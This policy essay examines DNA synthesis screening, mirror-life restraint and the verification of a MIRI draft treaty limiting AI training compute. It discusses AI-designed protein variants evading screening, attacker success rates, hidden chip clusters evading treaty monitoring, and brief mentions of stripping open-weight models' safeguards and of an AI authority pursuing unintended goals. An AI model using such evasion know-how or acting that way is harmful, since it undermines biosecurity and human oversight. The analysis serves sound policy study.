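Companies began screening before any government required it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private developers produced the first screening software in the mid-2000s. Leading suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. By 2025 it had 40 members from 10 countries, according to *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025).

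IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide, so the consortium includes at most about a fifth of them. The consortium has long claimed, by its own estimate, that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Both figures could be right if the members are mostly large companies. Neither figure shows how many suppliers screen well, since some non-members screen and a member could screen badly. The number of suppliers matters more here than their capacity, because an attacker needs only one that will fill the order.

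Gammack calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system". A company that screens pays for the checks, delays some orders and occasionally turns away a sale that a less careful competitor may then win. The public gets nearly all the benefit. Suppliers also know of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so the danger can seem remote. IFP reports that several tests, most of them unpublished, found screening across the industry inadequate. In 2025 the guide's team had a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions.

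IFP argues that screening can work without covering every supplier. In its model, an attacker may give up before ordering, get caught, or try again. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60%. IFP's target for 2030 is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen and for 90% of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

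Refusing dangerous orders achieves much more if suppliers also report them to the police, as a simpler calculation shows. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen orders, that they stop 90% of dangerous ones, and that an attacker chooses a supplier at random. The first order then succeeds 28% of the time. If a refusal has no other consequence, an attacker who makes up to three attempts succeeds 63% of the time. If half of all refusals lead to an arrest, attackers who keep trying until they succeed or are arrested succeed 44% of the time. If every refusal leads to an arrest, they succeed 28% of the time.

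IFP also relies on deterrence, and compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where it was introduced, although fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid. The comparison works for ordinary criminals, who want to stay out of prison. Members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual are by definition willing to sacrifice a lot, so the threat of prison should deter them less. They would still have reason to avoid a supplier that might ruin their plans.

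### Machines that print DNA

A benchtop synthesiser is a machine that prints DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Its owner doesn't have to send a sequence to a company, so the sequence isn't screened unless screening is built into the machine. Most current machines print short pieces, but IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* warns that future ones may be far more capable and easier to obtain.

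Bostrom would stop people from buying DNA synthesis machines. IFP describes a less drastic solution, in which each machine sends its jobs to a central screening service, with cryptography keeping the system secure. People could own a machine but could not print whatever they liked. The service would monitor a machine in a university much as an inspector would monitor a large supplier. This would achieve most of what Bostrom wants without making everyone order DNA by post.

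Controlling biotechnology through DNA suppliers will take more effort. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio write that, as far as they can tell, nobody in the world works full-time on securing benchtop DNA synthesizers. They also warn that, because of technical advances, screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough. They remain optimistic about screening, but say they would give it a lower priority if it stopped being robust.

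### Can screening keep up with AI?

Sequence checks look for resemblance to known threats, so they are less reliable when AI designs something unfamiliar. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*. Working entirely on computers, they used open-source AI to design variants of known dangerous proteins, more than 75,000 according to heise online's *Study*, and submitted the sequences to four commercial screening systems.

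Thousands of variants passed undetected in the first test. Wittmann and colleagues worked with the systems' developers to update the software. In a second trial, the updated systems caught 97% of the variants that seemed most dangerous, GlobalSpec reports. Because that figure covers only those variants, it shouldn't be compared directly with the thousands missed in the first test.

The study also doesn't show how many working toxins could get through, because its sequences were predictions and some of the proteins might do nothing if made. But the update dealt with variants of proteins already on the list of threats, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considered predicting dangerous proteins that do not exist yet a significant challenge. By November 2026, Monrad and colleagues thought that more capable AI agents might make many screening procedures inadequate unless developers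 updated the procedures again.

A world government would have to use the same software, so it would miss the same 3%. It could order every supplier to install an update, which is an advantage when some suppliers don't screen at all. But the developers in this study fixed the problem through voluntary cooperation, and speed and technical skill mattered more than legal authority.

### What does the law require?

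In the United States, the most important screening rules apply to people who take federal research money. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), explains that a framework issued in April 2024 required them to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed its screening practices. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed that deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* argued that the order had created uncertainty instead of strengthening oversight.

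The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as a clear improvement. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, when anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that an approved system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified.

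Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. But privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. A supplier with both kinds of customer may find it easier to screen them all, while a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start screening. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding from Congress.

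The policy also conflicts with one of IFP's conditions for success, which is that attackers don't know which suppliers screen. IFP warns against publishing a list of those that do, but researchers who must buy from certified suppliers need some way to identify them, and attackers might be able to use it too. A law covering every supplier would largely solve this problem, because certification would no longer show which suppliers screen and which don't.

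Two bills in Congress would come close to that. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It also covers resellers and makers of benchtop machines who sell to people in the United States. The House bill was introduced on 31 August and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. Both bills expire in January 2027 if Congress has not passed them, and NTI hopes the next Congress will pass a combined version early on.

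Political support for compulsory screening is unusually broad. In June 2026 Nobel laureates, leaders of American DNA companies and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which helped organise the letter. Some signatories have interests of their own. DNA companies that already screen want competitors to bear the same cost, and AI companies may prefer controls on DNA to controls on their models.

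Elsewhere, governments have proposed more than they have enacted.

| Jurisdiction | Main measure | Who must follow screening rules in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy of November 2026, phased in by October 2027 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want their business |
| European Union | Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 | Nobody, until the Parliament and member governments adopt it |
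| United Kingdom | Government screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary |
| China | Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021 | DNA suppliers have no general duty to screen |

The EU proposal is mostly meant to reduce regulation of biotechnology, but it includes compulsory screening. IFP reports that the British government made compulsory screening a priority in 2025 and that New Zealand has introduced legislation. China's Biosecurity Law lets the government draw up a list of sensitive equipment and biological materials. Buyers must register purchases of listed items, which private individuals may not buy or own. Some Chinese suppliers also screen voluntarily as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

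### Rules for laboratories

DNA suppliers cannot control what a customer does after a legitimate order arrives, so governments also regulate research. On 20 July 2026 the White House issued a policy against "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. The policy limits federal funding for this work and for some research abroad, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Like the rules on DNA orders, it does not fully cover privately funded work. According to the policy, only new legislation could stop such research at every American organisation.

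Scientists have sometimes paused research without a law requiring it. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the following year and agreed on safety rules. In 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and later extended it to about a year. Researchers used both pauses to discuss precautions and then resumed the work, so neither shows that scientists can give up a line of research for good.

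### Mirror life

A more ambitious attempt at restraint began in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror life. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from the left-handed form of amino acids and its DNA from the right-handed form of a sugar. Chemists can make some mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but nobody has made a living cell from them.

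The scientists feared that a mirror bacterium might evade much of the immune system in people, animals and plants, since immune defences often recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to try to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for such work, unless strong new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They did not ask anyone to stop making mirror-image molecules. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

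Researchers discussed the warning at an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, and at conferences in Paris that June and Manchester that September. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, an advisory body, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. None of this is legally binding, and no inspectorate checks laboratories. Restraint depends on funding, reputation and the unwillingness of the few people who have the skills to make it.

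Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, disagreed with the warning in *Nature* in 2025. He argued that a mirror bacterium is far beyond current abilities and that fear of one should not hold back useful research on mirror molecules. Others doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food to flourish. People who agree about the danger disagree on where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, might produce mirror drugs cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

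Conditions for voluntary restraint on mirror bacteria are nearly ideal. No company sells them, no army relies on them, and a government that released them could not expect to protect its own people. The scientists also acted before anyone could make them, so nobody had to surrender a working weapon, as the United States would have had to under the Baruch Plan. Restraint will be harder to maintain if mirror drugs become profitable and many more laboratories learn the early steps, because a single laboratory that misjudged the risk could then go ahead despite the restraint of the others, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

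A world government could turn the moratorium into law, but it would still have to settle the dispute over which research to prohibit. If its scientists were too cautious, useful work would stop everywhere. If they were not cautious enough, there would be no independent funder or national regulator to turn down dangerous projects.

### What do the rules cost researchers?

Screening costs little per order, but Gammack says that it delays some orders. A researcher working on a dangerous virus is probably more likely to face questions than one working on yeast. Under the new American policy, one researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so administrators may add checks beyond those the rules require.

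IFP cites British research estimating that compulsory screening in the United Kingdom would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, and a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. These figures imply costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of about £210 million. The costs are easier to estimate than the benefits, which depend on how likely screening is to prevent a pandemic. Still, the policy would clearly lose money only if the benefits were less than a third of the estimate.

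Rules can also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the policy's challenges. Free screening tools reduce this danger. AEI also argues that uniform standards would support innovation.

Bans on research can hinder science much more than screening does. From October 2014 to December 2017, the American government paused funding for certain experiments on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause halted 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten of them, including five on MERS, for which researchers were still trying to develop treatments. Nobody can say what the remaining projects would have discovered, or whether stopping them prevented an accident.

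These burdens may fall disproportionately on researchers in poorer countries. Suppliers check customers' publications and institutional affiliations, which a new laboratory in a country with few universities may lack. Sanctions lists can exclude legitimate scientists along with dangerous ones. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the July 2026 policy also tightened oversight of foreign collaborations, on which many laboratories in poorer countries depend for money and equipment.

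Bostrom's version would also disadvantage researchers who are far from the suppliers. DNA Script, which sells benchtop machines, says that researchers far from the main DNA suppliers face long delivery times, and it has arranged to sell its machines in Latin America, South Korea and Japan. The company has an interest in saying so, but the problem is plausible. If only a few companies in rich countries could make DNA, everyone else would depend on those companies and on the governments that regulate them. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention already argue about access to biological materials, and this dependence would give them another reason to argue. Benchtop machines that need permission for each job would be a better compromise, as long as the screening service treated foreign laboratories fairly.

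### Does controlling suppliers require a singleton?

Screening has to cover most of the 200 suppliers, but they are concentrated in a few places, so monitoring them doesn't require reducing their number to a handful. By IFP's count, 33% of gene-length suppliers are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. These are shares of companies, not of sales.

If the United States, the European Union and China all required screening and every company complied, coverage would reach 69%. About a third of the suppliers elsewhere would also have to screen to bring the total to 80%. The United States and the European Union alone would cover only 36%, well below the level at which IFP's model shows a substantial benefit. Without a Chinese law, reaching 80% would require about 70% of all other suppliers, including the Chinese ones, to screen voluntarily. China's participation is therefore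 close to essential, though coverage could reach 80% without a world government.

An agreement on screening DNA orders would avoid the conflict between inspection and military secrecy that defeated the Baruch Plan. A government that wants to check foreign DNA suppliers can place test orders, as NIST plans to do in the United States, and see which suppliers object to filling them. The results would show how careful a company is but reveal little about its country's defences. Governments would have to agree on the test sequences and keep them confidential, which is a much smaller concession than opening a weapons laboratory to inspectors.

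Trade might spread screening even without an agreement. Hopkins argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep American customers. IFP's team spoke to a German supplier that had begun using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, predicts that the same pressure will work on Chinese companies.

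That pressure lasts only while Chinese companies expect to keep selling to Americans, and the United States is restricting ties with Chinese biotechnology for other reasons. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) reports that the Treasury proposed a ban on certain American investments in the sector in October 2026, and that officials were due to publish a list of Chinese "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December. A Chinese supplier that loses its American customers anyway has no commercial reason to follow American screening rules. These restrictions could therefore weaken the best available substitute for a treaty with China.

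In the earlier calculation, with 80% coverage, an attacker's first order succeeded 28% of the time. A world government that made every supplier screen equally well would reduce this to 10%. That gain is worthwhile, and might be decisive if a single success could kill billions. But states could get part of it without one by refusing to sell equipment and chemicals to countries that tolerate suppliers who don't screen orders, on the model of the Montreal Protocol.

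Supplier controls would do very little to stop a government that wants a biological weapon, because it can synthesise its own DNA or exempt a military laboratory from the rules it imposes on everyone else. Biopreparat did not need commercial DNA suppliers, and a modern successor could avoid them too.

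## Can limits on advanced AI be verified and enforced?

The most detailed plan for restraining AI by treaty is a draft agreement of fifteen articles, published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they think learning to build it safely could take decades. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe.

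Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but admit that governments lack the political will to do so.

### What would the draft agreement forbid?

Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, with possible exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

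By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the 10^24 limit, which is a tenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a low number partly to leave a margin for better training methods.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the chips at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, a legal, unmonitored cluster of that size could cross the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to cross the upper threshold of 10^24.

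A hundred such clusters working together could reach 10^24 in about a week if slow connections did not hold them back. The chips would cost about $50 million. The draft therefore restricts research into training one model across scattered sites. It also restricts research into better general-purpose training methods and better AI chips, but not work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis.

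### Who would be in charge?

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, so either government could block a decision. A technical body would run the monitoring. In an emergency, its head could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other states could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them.

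This would be strong global coordination, going further than the Montreal Protocol because it would limit a technology that many states consider vital to their security. But it would not be a singleton, because two governments that can veto each other are not a single agency. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the arrangement to the defensive military coalitions that former rivals have formed against an urgent common threat.

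For most other countries, however, the Council would look a lot like a single authority. It could change the rules without their consent, and its members could attack the data centres of countries that broke them.

The veto also weakens the checks on the two leading powers. Challenge inspections would need the Council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of suspected sites on their own territory. An accused member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has no right to refuse one. The draft partly compensates by relying on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to watch each other's countries, and by giving both governments everything the technical body learns.

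### Why control chips?

Advanced chips come from few suppliers and are hard to hide in large numbers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that sellers can also refuse a buyer and that regulators can measure computing power. Algorithms, data and trained models, by contrast, are information, so people can copy them at almost no cost and any number of people can use them at once.

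Under the draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. They could also monitor the special memory that AI chips need, since two or three companies make most of it. But China is developing its own supply chain, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country.

Finding chips that people already own is harder, especially in small clusters.

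| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding clusters above this size | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Hard, especially below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Very challenging |

A hundred thousand H100 chips draw at least 70 megawatts, and satellites can spot the power lines and waste heat. Sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful electric shower, so investigators would have to rely on sales records, informants and sting operations to find a cluster that small. But smaller clusters also take longer to train a forbidden model.

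Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing, because the draft allows people to keep running existing models. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could install slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. They could also use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the jobs operators had declared. Scher and colleagues think engineers might need two to five years to develop chips secure enough for remote monitoring. Until then, inspectors would need constant access to the sites, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

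Military and intelligence data centres are the hardest case. The draft allows less intrusive checks there to protect secrets, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably choose such a site. The Baruch Plan ran into a similar conflict between transparency and security. The conflict is less severe for AI, since inspectors would need to learn about particular buildings rather than a country's entire industrial base, but it would be most severe at military and intelligence sites, where cheating matters most.

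### Can inspectors detect forbidden research?

Better methods can get more out of a permitted number of chips, so inspectors would also have to look for forbidden research. Scher lists 28 possible ways to do this. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, and five at the use of known chips. The other three are meant to prevent dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading. Some of the 28 are familiar, such as interviews and search warrants, while others need years of technical work.

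Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to uncover secret projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, he favours software that reads researchers' code and reports only possible violations, so that inspectors don't see trade secrets. He also recommends reviewing the code for large training runs. A team might invent a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would probably want a large, monitored cluster to make full use of the method.

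The small scale of much AI research makes it hard to detect. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalent chips to develop. The MIRI draft would let people keep 16 such chips without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

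This count gives every innovation equal weight, which probably makes small clusters look more productive than they are. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Researchers could not simply scale them up from smaller versions. Chip limits might therefore prevent the most valuable half of the innovations, or more. However, past methods provide little evidence about a completely different approach to AI that might need few chips from the start.

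Skilled people are also scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate for everyone who matters to frontier development. Inspectors could interview a large share of a group that size. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

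Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any scientists, so there would be fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Secret data centres, which he already considers the hardest problem, would become even more dangerous.

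### How quickly would a fixed threshold erode?

A limit of 10^24 FLOP restricts how much computation developers use, but they can achieve more with that computation as training becomes more efficient. If training becomes *r* times as efficient each year, then after three years 10^24 FLOP will achieve what would take *r*^3 × 10^24 FLOP today. Developers could then match one of today's 10^24 FLOP models with only 10^24/*r*^3 FLOP.

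| Improvement per year | Value of the same compute after three years | FLOP then needed to match today's 10^24 model | Time needed on 16 H100s | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3.4 days | 2.6 |
| 16 times | about 4,100 times | 2.4 × 10^20 | 4 hours | 1.7 |

At the two higher rates, a model that is now illegal to train could be trained with less compute than the monitoring threshold within three years. Even at the lowest rate, a 10^24 FLOP training run three years from now would be equivalent to a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, well above the European threshold.

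Scher and colleagues use the rate of 3, which comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study. The rate of 16 is the low end of the 16 to 60 range in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after the main training run.

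All of these rates are uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached similar abilities with different amounts of compute. Its estimates of yearly improvement range from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, and it calls the method "quite unreliable". The range of 16 to 60 may be too high, because developers may have tuned newer models to do well on the tests. Many newer models also do extra computation when answering a question, which isn't counted as training compute.

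*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives one reason to hope that small secret projects would improve more slowly. An earlier study estimated that algorithmic efficiency had risen 22,000-fold in a decade, but the gain may have been only 20-fold for training runs of 10^16 FLOP. But an H100 can perform that many in about ten seconds, and the draft's monitoring threshold is a million times higher, so the slower rate may not apply to the clusters that would worry inspectors.

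The research restrictions are meant to reduce these rates. Suppose that research effort fell to 10% of its earlier level, the top of Scher's guess, and that the logarithm of efficiency grew 10% as fast. A yearly improvement of 3 times would fall to 1.12 times, and one of 16 times would fall to 1.32 times. After three years, the same compute would be only 1.4 or 2.3 times as effective, instead of 27 or 4,100 times. Progress would probably slow less than this, particularly if AI systems replaced the researchers who had stopped.

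Restricting algorithms might also miss the main source of improvement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains may come from better training data. Scher's 28 mechanisms include checks on data, but he warns that data improvements could be difficult to define and detect.

Regulators could respond by lowering the thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a shorter draft, provides for a review conference at least once a year. Scher and colleagues propose one only every three years, but their technical body could change the thresholds in between. But the permitted number of unmonitored chips would also have to fall. If it fell by a factor of 3 each year, the allowance of 16 would drop below one chip in about two and a half years. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and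 colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. Without effective research restrictions, the chip limits would probably gain only a few years.

### What about models that people have already downloaded?

Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can recall these copies. Scher and colleagues accept that people would keep using models released before the agreement, and they try only to prevent large modifications. But 16 unmonitored H100 chips could reach the draft's cap on further training, 10^23 FLOP, in 73 days, and removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less computation.

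The best open-weight models released before the agreement took effect would therefore remain available indefinitely. They seem to be months, rather than years, behind the best closed models. Scher suggests that the open-source community's knowledge of methods is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. DeepSeek and several other leading Chinese developers publish their weights. Neither estimate directly measures how far open-weight models lag, so the exact figure is uncertain.

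A short lag makes it risky to delay an agreement. Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could do much on their own to advance superintelligence. If an open-weight model can do this before an agreement takes effect, inspectors will have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. That would be much harder, because running a model takes relatively few chips.

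### What would happen to a state that broke the rules?

Under the draft, states would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time to try them, any member could sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Attacks would have to be proportionate and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010.

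The same measures would apply to countries that had never joined. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many governments would probably reject the idea that this right allows attacks on a country for training an AI model.

Such threats might deter a small state, but they are much less credible between the United States and China, since both have nuclear weapons. Each could also use its Council veto to block a formal finding that it had broken the rules. Either could violate the agreement quickly, because the draft allows large data centres to keep operating. 100,000 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP, the legal limit, in three hours, and could perform a thousand times that, 10^27, in 117 days.

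Under the draft, a state could withdraw legally by giving 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government determined to build superintelligence could refuse to do so. Scher and colleagues discuss stronger measures, such as kill switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

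Verification could still be useful without any threat of force. If each power expected to discover cheating within weeks, it could count on restarting its own programme before falling far behind, and its rival would gain less by cheating. This might keep a bilateral agreement stable as long as both governments feared superintelligence more than they feared each other. But it would do little to restrain a government that thought a few weeks' lead would be decisive.

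### What would the agreement cost?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would lose some of the benefits of more capable AI and that the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might leak sensitive information, and companies and investors would lose money. Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers and control computing.

They answer the last of these concerns by arguing that a race would be worse for freedom, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good answer if superintelligence is near and its builders could control it. But if superintelligence is a long way off, governments would gain these new powers decades before there was any such concentration of power to prevent.

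Whether a halt is justified also depends heavily on the estimated risk of extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance is unacceptable and would justify even a very long halt. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand could reasonably think that a halt is not worth decades of lost medical and economic progress, especially if it might fail.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for compute thresholds to work well. The wide range of efficiency estimates supports her argument. Scher and colleagues would largely agree that compute is a poor measure of danger, but they regard it as the best one available before training begins.

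Sastry and colleagues see promise in governing AI through compute, but they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. They warn that such governance could threaten privacy, centralise power, and create incentives to evade the rules. Almost no hobbyist could afford sixteen H100s, but a university department or a small company might well own more. The MIRI draft would therefore reach some way beyond the industrial-scale computing that Sastry and colleagues want governments to focus on.

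Some people who share MIRI's fears complain that the draft has no clear plan for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions, including years of success in getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, but leave the details open. The Council acts by consensus, so either member could keep the restrictions in place after the other decided they were no longer needed.

### Would a lighter agreement be enough?

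Governments could start by collecting information. Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry of AI chips and a requirement for developers and cloud companies to report how much compute they use for training. These measures would show governments who could run a dangerous project, though they would not stop one. They would also make a stricter agreement easier to introduce later, since inspectors would already know where most of the chips were.

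Licensing would require developers to show that a project was safe before starting it. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes a version with three tiers. Small projects would need no permission, while developers of larger ones would have to give evidence of safety to an international institution or a regulator it had certified. Only the institution could develop AI above a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The middle tier is more permissive than a ban, but the scheme as a whole is not clearly less restrictive than the MIRI draft, because it has the same cap. It would also bring the world closer to a singleton by giving one organisation a monopoly on the most powerful AI.

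Jurisdictional certification, which Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), would leave much more to individual states. An international body would certify countries instead of companies, and each country would regulate its own developers. Members would refuse to import goods that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and would restrict AI chip exports to those countries. These trade restrictions resemble the Montreal Protocol's, and the scheme would require about the same level of coordination.

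Foreign inspectors would mostly assess whether a country's regulator was doing its job, so companies would have to reveal fewer secrets. But a government could regulate its companies well and still run a dangerous project of its own, and the proposal does not cover military AI. Certification might work well against careless companies and lax regulators, but it would do much less to stop two governments from racing each other to superintelligence.

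## Who could create a global authority, and by what route?

MIRI's draft treaty would require two rival governments to accept limits on a technology in which each hopes to lead. A world government would require much larger concessions from many more states. A global authority might come about in roughly four ways.

| Route | Who has to agree | What might persuade them | What could go wrong on the way |
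|---|---|---|---|
| Consent among great powers | At least the United States and China | A frightening accident, or confidence that they could detect cheating | Years of talks produce no limits |
| Dominance by one state | Nobody outside that state | Rivals give in because they cannot catch up | Rivals attack first, or the leader cuts precautions to stay ahead |
| A joint project | The founding states, and probably the leading AI companies | A share of the profits and the votes | Excluded states build their own AI, or the host seizes the project |
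| An AI system as the authority | Whoever builds it | The belief that no human institution can cope | The AI pursues goals that nobody intended |

### How far have the United States and China got?

Governments that want to cooperate on AI can begin by talking, then promise to notify each other of accidents. Agreeing to binding limits is a much larger step, and enforcing them is larger still. By early December 2026, the United States and China were talking and had agreed to set up a notification channel, but they had announced no binding limits on AI.

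The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). President Trump expected little from his summit with Xi Jinping later that month. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is". The next day, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

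Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had made a more specific agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

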